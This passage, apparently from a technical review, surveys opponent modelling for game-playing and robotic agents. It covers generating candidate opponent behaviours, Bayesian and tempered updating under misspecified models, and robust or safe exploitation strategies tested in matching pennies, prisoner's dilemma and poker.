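where |Ω| is the number of the other agent's observations. In their example, four trees with two observations have 2, 5 and 12 different paths of one, two and three steps, and 2, 3 and 4 different subtrees. The diversity is 4 ÷ 1 + 8 ÷ 2 + 16 ÷ 4 = 12. The division gives early differences more weight, because early actions affect the interaction sooner. The other measure counts only the paths, which gives 7.5.

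The 2024 method by Pan and colleagues learns from a recording of the other agent's play. It cuts the recording into short sequences and assembles them into policy trees, which have gaps for any situation missing from the recording, such as a growl from the left followed by one from the right. A variational autoencoder then generates complete trees that resemble the recorded ones. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a probability distribution and reconstructs the input from random samples from that distribution. During training, errors at the first step of a three-step tree count twice as much as errors at the last.

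The program then selects ten trees, either by diversity or by a score called "information confusion degree". Pan and colleagues write that high confusion indicates unreliable decisions, but their selection step picks the trees with the highest score. The printed formula adds up −p × ln p over the nodes, with more weight on early ones, where p is the probability the network assigns to the chosen action. Before weighting, each term is zero when p is 1 and 0.35 when p is one half. As printed, the rule would favour trees with more uncertain decisions.

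In 2025, Pan and colleagues used swarm methods, which search with many simple units that share information. In their particle swarm, each unit is a string of actions that gradually copies actions from the best strings found so far. In their ant colony method, simulated ants build strings one action at a time, usually choosing the action that has scored highest and sometimes a random one. Both methods score a tree by the other agent's expected reward, as the genetic algorithm does.

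Pan and colleagues also adapt OPIAM's guarantee to the swarm methods, and conclude that the generated behaviours probably approach the true one as the number of iterations grows. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to samples of the quantity being estimated. OPIAM at least uses observations of the other agent's effects on the game, but the swarm methods use none. Starting from the same candidates, they produce the same range of trees whether the other agent is bold or cautious, so the trees cannot approach the true behaviour in both cases.

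*Generative Methods for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Pan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of recorded play with an adversarial autoencoder. One component of this network compresses the data, and a second is trained to distinguish the compressed data from random samples, which leads the first to produce a smoother range of outputs. The paper reports better I-DID performance in two standard problems.

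### The opponents in the tests

Tests of these methods mostly use the tiger problem and a drone pursuit. In this version of the tiger problem, both agents suffer if either opens the tiger's door alone, so the other agent's choice directly affects the subject agent.

| Method | Test opponents | Reported result | Was the opponent outside the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (2021) | Members of a set of 20 candidates | About −7 points instead of −20 against one opponent in a three-step tiger problem | No |
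| Diversity selection (2022) | Known or generated candidates | Usually higher rewards than with the known candidates alone | No |
| Diversity selection (2022) | Random trees based on the known candidates | Higher rewards with the measure that includes subtrees | Yes, but built from the same material |
| Variational autoencoder (2024) | Listed candidates | Higher rewards than with the original list or the genetic algorithm | No |
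| Swarm methods (2025) | Listed candidates | Higher rewards than with the genetic algorithm | No |
| Swarm methods (2025) | Four random models that differ from the 12 candidates | Higher rewards than with the original list, and usually highest with the particle swarm | Yes, but each acts optimally in the same tiger problem |

When the opponent comes from the expanded list, the comparison favours the new method, because its planner has the opponent's behaviour on its list and the original planner may not. A gain then shows that having the right candidate helps, but not that the method would have generated the right candidate for an opponent from outside that list.

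The two tests with opponents outside the list are better evidence. In both, the agent earned more with a more varied list than with the original one, although Pan and colleagues report the gains only in charts. The varied lists probably helped because they included trees close to the opponent's. But the generators could have produced these opponents. The random trees in the 2022 test came from the same known behaviours as the new candidates, and the opponents in the 2025 test differed from the candidates only in their initial beliefs about the tiger.

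None of these methods can represent an opponent that learns from one game to the next and exploits the subject agent's habits, because each candidate they generate is a policy tree that covers one game of fixed length. The autoencoder has an advantage if the recording comes from the real opponent, but it still has to extrapolate to situations that the recording lacks. A harder test would use human opponents, or programs written by someone who had not seen the generator.

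Greater diversity can also reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier game of matching pennies, an agent gains 0.2 points a round when its only candidate model has a 0.95 chance of heads. If a generator adds the 0.45 candidate for diversity, the agent comes to believe it and loses 0.2 points a round.

In the 2022 experiments, rewards mostly rose with diversity, but they dipped slightly in the drone problem under one of the two diversity measures. Pan and colleagues suggest that future measures should account for the subject agent's decision quality. They add that this is difficult because the agent has to choose its candidates before it can work out its plan.

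## Bayesian remedies and their tests

An agent can still be confident in a wrong model after more candidates are added. Some remedies therefore keep the same candidates and change how much the agent trusts them.

### Checking whether a model fits at all

Bayes' rule only compares candidate models with each other, whereas the test in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) checks whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from a given model. That model may be one candidate or the belief-weighted mixture of all of them.

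1. In each round, the agent draws an imaginary action from the model, which builds up an imaginary history alongside the real one.
2. It scores both histories by how well they fit the model's predictions and takes the difference.
3. It draws 50 more imaginary histories and compares each with the first. These differences show how much variation chance produces when the model is right.
4. It fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the 50 differences. It rejects the model if the curve's height at the real difference is below 1% of its peak.

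After t rounds, the test statistic is

T = (1 ÷ t) × sum over rounds τ and scores k of wₖ × (zₖ(real history up to τ) − zₖ(imaginary history up to τ)),

where zₖ is a score and wₖ its weight. One score takes the probability that the model gave to each observed action, divides it by the highest probability the model gave to any action, and averages the results. Another measures the overlap between the actual and predicted frequencies of each action.

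The 1% threshold is stricter than a p-value cutoff of 1%. A symmetric bell curve falls to 1% of its peak about three standard deviations from the centre, where a conventional test would give a p-value of 0.24%. In the earlier game of matching pennies, a count of heads would reject the 0.45 candidate after about 100 rounds. The test with the first score needs about 200, because averaging over all the shorter histories gives early rounds extra weight. By then the agent has lost about 40 points.

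Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, in which the other agent's action probabilities varied at random from round to round. Half of the tested models were correct. With suitable scores, the test made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 actions. With the overlap score alone, it rarely detected a wrong model, because the random probabilities average out to the same frequencies.

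A later experiment used 78 two-player games with opponents that react to the agent. The test still handled correct models well, but its results on wrong ones were mixed. If the opponent differs from the model only in situations that the agent's play never brings about, the test cannot detect the difference, however much data it has. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, but random play lowers the agent's reward.

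Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that after repeated rejections, the agent could construct another model or fall back on a maximin strategy, which has the highest guaranteed payoff against any opponent. They test neither option. In matching pennies, the fallback is to toss a coin, which would stop the losses. But in the earlier game against the opponent who throws Rock 80% of the time, the test would also soon reject candidate A, even though the plan based on A earns 0.7 points a round and throwing at random earns nothing. An agent should therefore compare its recent rewards with the fallback's guaranteed payoff before giving up its plan.

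### Catch-all candidates and probability floors

A designer can also add a catch-all candidate, which gives every action the same probability. Suppose the agent in rock-paper-scissors assigns 99% of its belief to an ordinary candidate that throws Rock 98% of the time and Paper and Scissors 1% each, and the remaining 1% to a catch-all. The opponent then throws Scissors.

| | Belief in the ordinary candidate | Belief in the catch-all | Predicted chance of Rock | Best response |
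|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.974 | Paper |
| After one Scissors | 0.748 | 0.252 | 0.817 | Paper |
| After two Scissors | 0.082 | 0.918 | 0.386 | Paper |

The agent quickly shifts its belief to the catch-all but keeps throwing Paper. Every throw earns zero on average against a uniformly random opponent, so the catch-all adds nothing to the expected payoff of any throw, and any belief left in the ordinary candidate gives Paper the highest expected payoff. If the opponent always throws Scissors, the agent loses every round while being almost certain that its ordinary candidate is wrong.

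The catch-all needs either a fallback plan or the ability to learn. Suppose it learns by predicting each throw with probability (times seen + 1) ÷ (rounds played + 3). After two Scissors, the agent assigns 94% probability to the catch-all, expects a third Scissors with probability 0.57, and switches to Rock. This works because the game has only one situation to learn about. In a larger game, the agent would have to collect counts for each situation separately.

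Noisy observations also weaken the effect. In the earlier tiger example, the agent hears a creak when its only candidate model predicts that the other agent is listening, so it dismisses the creak as noise and opens the right-hand door. Suppose a uniform catch-all has 5% of the belief just before the creak, and the two possible false signals are equally likely. The creak and the growl raise the catch-all's share to 19%, but the agent still puts the chance of the tiger being on the left at 95% and opens the door. The catch-all would have needed about 27% of the belief beforehand for the agent to keep listening.

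A probability floor keeps the agent's belief in each candidate from falling below a set minimum. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) uses one so that the agent can return to a candidate it had ruled out. Against the first section's opponent, who lulls the agent and then switches to Rock, a floor of 1% would cut the agent's losing streak from seventeen rounds to four. The floor makes the agent change its mind faster, but only between behaviours already among the candidates.

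### Tempered posteriors

Another option is to give each observation less weight. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the observed action to a power η, called the learning rate:

new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × (probability of the action under m)^η.

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and 0 leaves the starting belief unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed how much lowering the rate can help when a program fits curves to data. About half of their data points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on a flat line, but every candidate model had the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was the best candidate, but ordinary Bayesian updating shifted belief to increasingly complicated curves as the data grew.

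Their Safe Bayes method chooses η by checking how well the belief formed from earlier data predicts each new point. It scores each candidate's predictions separately, because a mixture of bad candidates can predict deceptively well. In one example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary updating.

Tempering corrected a belief that had failed to settle on the best candidate, but the target is still the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, as in Berk's theorem. For the curves, that candidate also gave the smallest squared error, but in matching pennies it loses money. With an η of 0.1, the agent keeps playing heads, correctly, for about 43 typical rounds instead of four, and then makes the same mistake. Safe Bayes would not choose a low η here, because it does so only when the ordinary belief fails to concentrate,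 and this belief concentrates within ten rounds.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η, can improve predictions in small samples when η is fixed, but has no meaningful effect in moderate to large ones. A related method, the coarsened posterior, assumes that the data only approximately match what the model would produce. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes this method as roughly equivalent to tempering with an η that depends on the sample size.

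For example, η could shrink so that the whole history never counts for more than four ordinary rounds. The matching pennies agent would then typically keep about 11% of its belief on the 0.95 candidate, just enough to keep playing heads and winning. But this works only because its starting belief happened to favour the right side. The agent would also learn just as little from a good list of candidates.

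Tempering changes only the weights on the candidate models, so no choice of η can add a behaviour that is missing from all of them. If every candidate assigns an action probability zero, that probability stays zero after tempering, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

Some missing behaviours, however, lie between the candidates. A mixture of 70% of the 0.45 candidate and 30% of the 0.95 candidate gives heads a probability of 0.6. Ordinary and tempered updating both end up with a single candidate instead of this mixture. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a belief that stays spread over several candidates when doing so improves prediction. An agent that found the right mixture would play heads and win 0.2 points a round.

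Acting on a randomly drawn candidate does not solve the problem either. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses an agent with two candidate models, both wrong. In each period, the agent draws one at random according to its belief and acts as if it were correct. As in the earlier example of the park and the station, the belief may settle on a candidate that is supported by the data that result from acting on it, and which candidate this is depends on chance. The belief may also never settle.

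### Policy reuse and the detection of new opponents

An agent can also judge its models by the rewards they lead to. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), the agent has a library of ready-made policies and a record of how much each one tends to earn against each known type of task or opponent. It plays a policy π, receives a signal σ such as its reward, and updates its belief in each type τ:

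new belief in τ ∝ old belief in τ × P(σ | τ, π).

Rosman and colleagues group two tasks into one type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same reward in both. Unlike value equivalence, this criterion separates "always heads" from "always tails", because it compares how well the same policy does against each.

Bayesian Policy Reuse (BPR) measures regret against the best policy in the library. If every policy in the library loses to a new opponent, an agent can have zero regret and still lose every game. BPR+, an extension by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, tries to detect new opponents. It averages the probability of the last seven rewards under each known opponent strategy. If the average is below 0.8 for every strategy, the agent plays exploratory moves to learn how the opponent responds to the last round, then computes a new policy and adds it to the library.

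One test of BPR+ used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other. The opponents were Bully, which always defects, tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move, and Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. When a BPR+ agent that knew only tit-for-tat and Pavlov met Bully, it took about 60 rounds to detect and learn the new strategy. When Bully returned later, the agent recognised it in three rounds.

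Rewards can also fail to reveal that the opponent has changed strategy, as the next table shows. The agent knew all three strategies, and the opponent switched strategies halfway through 100 rounds. "Drift exploration" means occasionally trying other moves even when the current policy seems to work. The figures are average points per round.

| Opponent's switch | Agent told of the switch | BPR+ with drift exploration | BPR+ without it |
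|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Average of all six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 |

The best response to Bully is to defect, and tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. An agent that never explores therefore sees no change and continues to earn 1 point a round when it could earn 3. Exploration slightly lowers the agent's score in most other cases.

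Testing a model by the rewards the agent receives has an advantage over testing its predicted actions, because the reward test would accept the earlier doorway model, whose predictions mix up left and right without reducing the robot's reward. However, the reward test wrongly accepts a model when the agent earns what it expects but could earn more.

BPR+ also assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy while the agent is learning it. If the opponent switched during those 60 rounds, the agent could end up with a model of neither strategy. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) later presented a method guaranteed to detect switches with high probability, but after detecting a switch, the agent still has to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar strategy.

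*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) added a level of nested reasoning, so that the agent considers opponents that also use policy reuse. In a simulated soccer game, this agent won 99.8% of games against such an opponent, while ordinary policy reuse won 49.8%. The agent infers that the opponent's strategy is new when its own recent win rate falls below a threshold. In tests with one hand-designed new strategy per game, it detected the change and learned a good response, while a method restricted to its original library failed. The paper's proof of correct detection covers only strategies already in the library.

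### Predicting people with variable confidence

When the other agent is a person, a robot may not have time to learn a new model before it has to move out of the way. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep one model of a person's goals and let the robot learn how far to trust it. The probability that the person takes action u is

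P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible actions),

where Q(u) is the value of the action under the model. A high β means that the person almost always takes the best action, while a β of zero makes every action equally likely. Other researchers often treat β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule. Between updates it evens out the belief slightly, so that old evidence fades and confidence can recover.

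Suppose a person five metres from a known goal can take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right, and Q is minus the total distance walked. The robot initially assigns 99% probability to β = 10 and 1% to β = 0.05, so it predicts a step towards the goal with probability 0.99. If the person steps sideways, the probability of β = 0.05 rises to 99%, and the robot predicts that the next step will be towards the goal with probability 0.27. Its forecast now spreads in all directions, so it keeps further away from the person.

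Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. When the drone's model included the places people were walking to, learning β made little difference. When people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the model, the drone that learned β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner. Drones with a fixed β of 10 or 0.05 came closer to people. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances from them, but the drone that learned β was several seconds faster.

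A low β is less cautious than it may appear, because it describes someone who picks a new direction at random for each step and so tends to stay near the starting point. In the four-direction example, the chance of such a person walking ten steps straight towards an unknown goal would be about one in a million, although real people often do this. This may help explain why the drone with permanently low confidence also came too close.

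The drone plans to keep the risk of collision below 1%, but it estimates a route's risk from the single riskiest moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The planner also assumes that people do not react to the drone, and recorded walks cannot test this assumption. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues work on the approach.

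### Opponents outside the training data

Recent papers often use "unknown opponent" to mean one whose identity is hidden but whose strategy is among the models considered. In *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), a pursuer chases an evader whose strategy comes from the same set used to prepare the pursuer's responses. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), the agent maintains a belief over four styles of play: aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic.

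In-context opponent models are neural networks that take the history of play as input and adapt their predictions or actions without further training. They have no list of candidate models, but their training data still shape what they can infer. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for instance, starts by training a network on 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games between randomly generated agents, which gives the network a much broader starting point than a few named styles.

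*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context learners in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver meals. The learners trained on records of play with 80 partners that had learned the game, then played 100 games with each of several partners that followed hand-written rules.

| Method | Average return, familiar kitchens | Average return, new kitchens |
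|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, which imitates a learner's progress | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the best action | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, which learns to maximise reward | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The learners did not improve over the 100 games, and longer histories and larger networks made little difference. But the average scores partly reflect the partners' ability. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the first two methods scored zero with the two least capable kinds of partner and 40 with the most capable kind, which could do the work alone. The clearest failure was in another kitchen, where these two methods scored −18 and −23 with the least capable partners, while random actions scored zero.

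Language models can also serve as opponent models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model simulates the other negotiator based on earlier rounds. When its predictions are uncertain, they lean towards outcomes that favour the agent using the model. By contrast, Fisac and colleagues' robot becomes more cautious as its model fails.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (*Beyond Successful Play*, 2026) separated good play from good prediction in a 50-round hide-and-seek game structured like matching pennies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on games against several programmed opponents. Against one that models how its opponent learns, Qwen's score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, which was not among the training opponents, it scored +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider.

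They also trained a version of the small model to predict the opponent's next move. Its squared error was 0.012 when it was given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it had to infer them from the history. They then trained it further with this information left out of half the examples. This reduced its error without the information by about a third on a fresh set of games, though its predictions became worse for the simplest of the opponents that form beliefs.

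GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty, and its main obstacle was identifying the opponent's beliefs. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's actual beliefs, the share of its choices that matched the best response rose from 67% to 96%, in a small test of 54 decisions. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Newer models may do better.

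## Robust responses and their tests in poker

The methods in the previous section change what the agent believes about its opponent, while robust methods limit how much the agent can lose if that belief is wrong. Suppose the agent is playing matching pennies, where it wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ, and its model predicts that the opponent will show heads 80% of the time. The best response is to show heads in every round, which earns an average of 0.6 points a round if the model is right. But if the opponent always shows tails, the agent loses every round. Tossing a fair coin would earn zero on average against any opponent.

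The exploitability of a strategy is the most it can lose to any opponent, relative to the game's guaranteed value. It is 1 for "always heads" and 0 for the coin toss.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly a best response to one opponent can do against others in two-player Texas hold'em. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for five million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each. They report winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The best response to a program called A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand from A60, but lost between 305 and 701 to every other program. A60 is so weak that a near-equilibrium program beat it by 93, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it.

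Smaller errors in the model reduce winnings less. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same calculation stopped at different points. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106 millibets a hand, and the best response to S1399 won 75.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The subject agent plays its equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which a hidden random draw before each hand decides how the opponent will play. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it is free to play in whatever way hurts the subject agent most. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model.

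In the matching pennies example, the opponent's overall chance of showing heads is

0.8 × p + (1 − p) × y,

where y is the chance of heads when the opponent is free. The lowest possible value is 0.8p, when the free opponent always shows tails.

| p | Lowest overall chance of heads | Restricted Nash response | Payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
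| 0.5 | 0.40 | Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.50 | Anything from a fair coin to always heads | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to −1 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | Always heads | 0.6 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | Always heads | 0.6 | −1 |

When p is below 0.625, the free opponent can show enough tails to make the two sides equally likely overall and can punish any lean towards heads, so the agent tosses a coin. Above 0.625, heads is more likely whatever the free opponent does, and the agent switches to always showing heads. In the earlier game, where the opponent shows heads 60% of the time and the agent believes the 0.45 candidate, the agent would toss a coin at any p below about 0.91 and avoid its losses.

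Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. In the modified game, the free opponent already holds the restricted Nash response to its worst-case result. A strategy that is no more exploitable would do at least as well against that opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response could not have been an equilibrium strategy.

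In poker the trade-off changes gradually with p, because a hand involves many decisions that need not all switch at the same p. Johanson and colleagues varied p against two of the programs and found that giving up a small amount of winnings greatly reduced exploitability. They then chose p for each of the seven programs so that exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand, and repeated the tournament. The table shows averages of their published results.

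| Strategy | Against the program it was built for | Against the other six programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 563 | −141 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 45 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 64 | 64 |

The restricted response won an average of 143 millibets a hand more than the near-equilibrium program when its model was right, and 19 less when its model was wrong. By these figures, the restricted response is the better choice if the model has more than about a 12% chance of being right. The two weakest programs dominate the averages, but leaving out the responses built for them gives almost the same threshold. The restricted response was also much less sensitive to small errors in the model. The one built for S1399 won 105 millibets a hand from S1239, compared with 111 for the one built for S1239 itself.

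A further test used opponents from outside the model space. Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive player that chose among responses to four programs according to how well each response was doing, then matched it against two independently written competition programs. The player won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it chose among restricted responses, but it did poorly when it chose among best responses. Two opponents are a small sample, but this is a harder test than drawing the opponent from the planner's own list.

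### Allowing for small deviations

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, call it "excessively conservative" to prepare for an opponent that plays the perfect counter-strategy. They argue that if the agent is fairly confident in its model, it should instead consider what happens when the opponent's behaviour differs slightly from the prediction.

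A small deviation by the opponent from the agent's model can do only limited harm. Let M be the largest payoff in absolute size and N the number of actions the opponent can take. If the predicted probability of every action is within ε ÷ (M × N) of the true one, the payoff of any strategy is within ε of what the agent expects. In matching pennies, M is 1 and N is 2, so an error of 0.1 in the chance of heads changes the payoff by at most 0.2. An agent that always shows heads and expects 0.6 points a round will therefore earn at least 0.4 on average.

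The limit is much weaker in sequential games, because each "action" in the calculation is a complete plan. The three-step tiger problem has 2,187 policy trees even without creaks, and rewards can reach 300 points in absolute size. To guarantee an error below 1 point, the agent would have to predict each tree's probability to within about 1.5 in a million.

In matching pennies, the two approaches are more similar than one would expect from the objection. A restricted response with p = 0.875 allows for a chance of heads as low as 0.7, as would an agent that expected an error of up to 0.1. The difference matters more in poker, where the free opponent can combine many decisions into one damaging plan. But allowing for small deviations would not cover an opponent like A60, which plays nothing like most of the models.

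### Trust that depends on the data

A restricted Nash response applies one level of trust to the whole model, although an agent usually has much more data about some situations than others. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested the consequences of this against an overly aggressive poker program that could lose at most 28 millibets a game.

With a model based on a million games, raising p kept improving results against the model but eventually worsened results against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. Part of the problem was that the model assumed the program would call in any situation where it had not been observed. Records of the program playing against itself were also useless because they left out too many such situations.

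The data-biased response sets p separately for each situation, based on n, the number of times the agent has observed the opponent there. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for setting p from n.

| Observations | One-step rule | Ten-step rule | Linear rule | Curve, n ÷ (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
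| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Where the agent has no data, trust is zero, so the agent prepares for the worst case instead of assuming the opponent will call. The one-step rule still did worse against the real program as the maximum trust rose, because it assigns full trust to frequencies based on a single observation. The other three rules avoided this problem even with the maximum at 1.

With only 100 or 1,000 games of data, the linear rule gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1. It could also use self-play records. None of the results in the paper's charts exceeds 20 of the 28 millibets available. The opponent in these tests was the same unchanging program that had supplied the data, so the tests show how to handle scarce data but not how to handle an opponent that has changed.

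### Worst-case choice over a set of priors

Johanson and Bowling also give the curve rule a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian agent needs a prior but may have no good reason to prefer one to another. It can instead consider a set of priors and choose the strategy with the best expected payoff under the least favourable one. This gives an ordinary best response if the set contains a single prior, and an equilibrium strategy if it contains every possible prior.

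They prove that the data-biased response with trust n ÷ (n + s) is the worst-case choice for a particular set. It contains all priors that treat each situation separately and carry no more weight than s imaginary observations. (These are Dirichlet distributions, which add imaginary counts to the real ones.)

In matching pennies, suppose the agent has seen its opponent show H heads and T tails. The prior least favourable to showing heads makes all s imaginary observations tails, which puts the chance of heads at H ÷ (H + T + s). This is above one half only if H − T is greater than s. The agent therefore chooses its move by tossing a coin until the opponent has shown one side over s more times than the other. After four heads and one tail, the agent shows heads if s is 1, but still tosses a coin if s is 10.

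*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* takes a related approach, modelling the opponent as a set of strategies that contains the true one with high probability. For example, after eight heads in ten rounds, a 95% confidence interval for the opponent's chance of heads is 0.44 to 0.97. This includes 0.5, so a cautious agent would toss a coin. After 80 heads in 100 rounds, the interval is 0.71 to 0.87, and the agent can safely show heads if the opponent's chance of heads is fixed.

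### Opponents that feign a weakness

An opponent can also mislead the agent deliberately. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts extremely conservatively and turns aggressive once the other player begins to take advantage. A player may also look conservative by chance after a run of bad cards, notice this, and then exploit the impression.

An opponent can easily exploit the rule of waiting for a lead greater than s. With s = 1, the opponent shows heads twice, which gives heads a lead of two. The agent then shows heads, but the opponent shows tails and wins, and the lead falls to one. The agent returns to tossing a coin, and the opponent shows heads again to restore the lead. As this cycle repeats, the agent is sure to lose every second round and breaks even on average in the others. After 100 rounds it is down 49 points on average, and the opponent's record of 51 heads and 49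 tails looks like that of a fair coin.

Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a form of safe exploitation that prevents this. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that it relies on "gifts", mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected payoff even when the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from gifts and never risks more than that total.

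Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, since heads and tails do equally well against a coin toss. Suppose the opponent can also refuse to show its coin, but must then give the agent half a point. The agent still believes the opponent favours heads.

| Round | Total before | Agent's chance of heads | Opponent's choice | Agent's expected payoff | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuses | +0.5 | 0.5 |
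| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Heads | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Tails | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | Tails | 0 | 0 |

The opponent tricked the agent in round 3, but won back only what it had given away in the first two rounds. An opponent therefore cannot make an overall profit on average by feigning weakness.

The total has to count expected payoffs, not actual winnings. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin for one point in the first round and, if it wins, risks that point in the second round and loses it. Half the time it ends with zero. The other half, it loses the first round, has no winnings to risk, and ends at −1. Its average result is −0.5, even though it risked only what it had won in the second round.

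The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is impractical to compute in large games. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to start from an approximate equilibrium strategy. The adapted algorithms guarantee only that the agent will do no worse than that strategy does in its worst case.

Safe exploitation gains nothing in games without gifts, however predictable the opponent is. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that accepting a small fixed risk makes gains possible. Its method loses at most 2 points on average over a match of matching pennies of any length. Against an opponent with a lasting weakness, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At first, the method tosses a coin in almost every round and only rarely follows a learning algorithm. Whenever the coin toss has clearly done worse than the best fixed choice, the method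 restarts the learning algorithm with double the weight.

The agent can be slow to shift to the learning algorithm. With the published settings for a match of 10,000 rounds, the initial weight on that algorithm is about 0.4%. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the agent would need roughly 7,500 rounds to stop relying on the coin. The guarantee also requires that the equilibrium strategy use every action. If it uses only some, the agent can restrict itself to those, but may miss chances to win.

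### Checking a strategy before playing it

An agent can also calculate a strategy's exploitability before using it. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested a four-step method for this in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker.

1. It compares how often the opponent takes each action with the equilibrium frequencies, and picks out differences too large to be due to chance.
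2. It builds a cautious model that assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model at several levels of p.
4. It calculates each response's exact exploitability in the full game, and plays only responses within a set budget.

The table shows results against 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Average gains are for the last fifth of the hands.

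| Method | Average gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's real strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Random choice between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Choosing at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response earned slightly more, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget. The data-biased response with a fixed p did nearly as well as the new method and happened to stay within the budget. The main advantage of the check is that it guarantees the budget is met. In a smaller comparison, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

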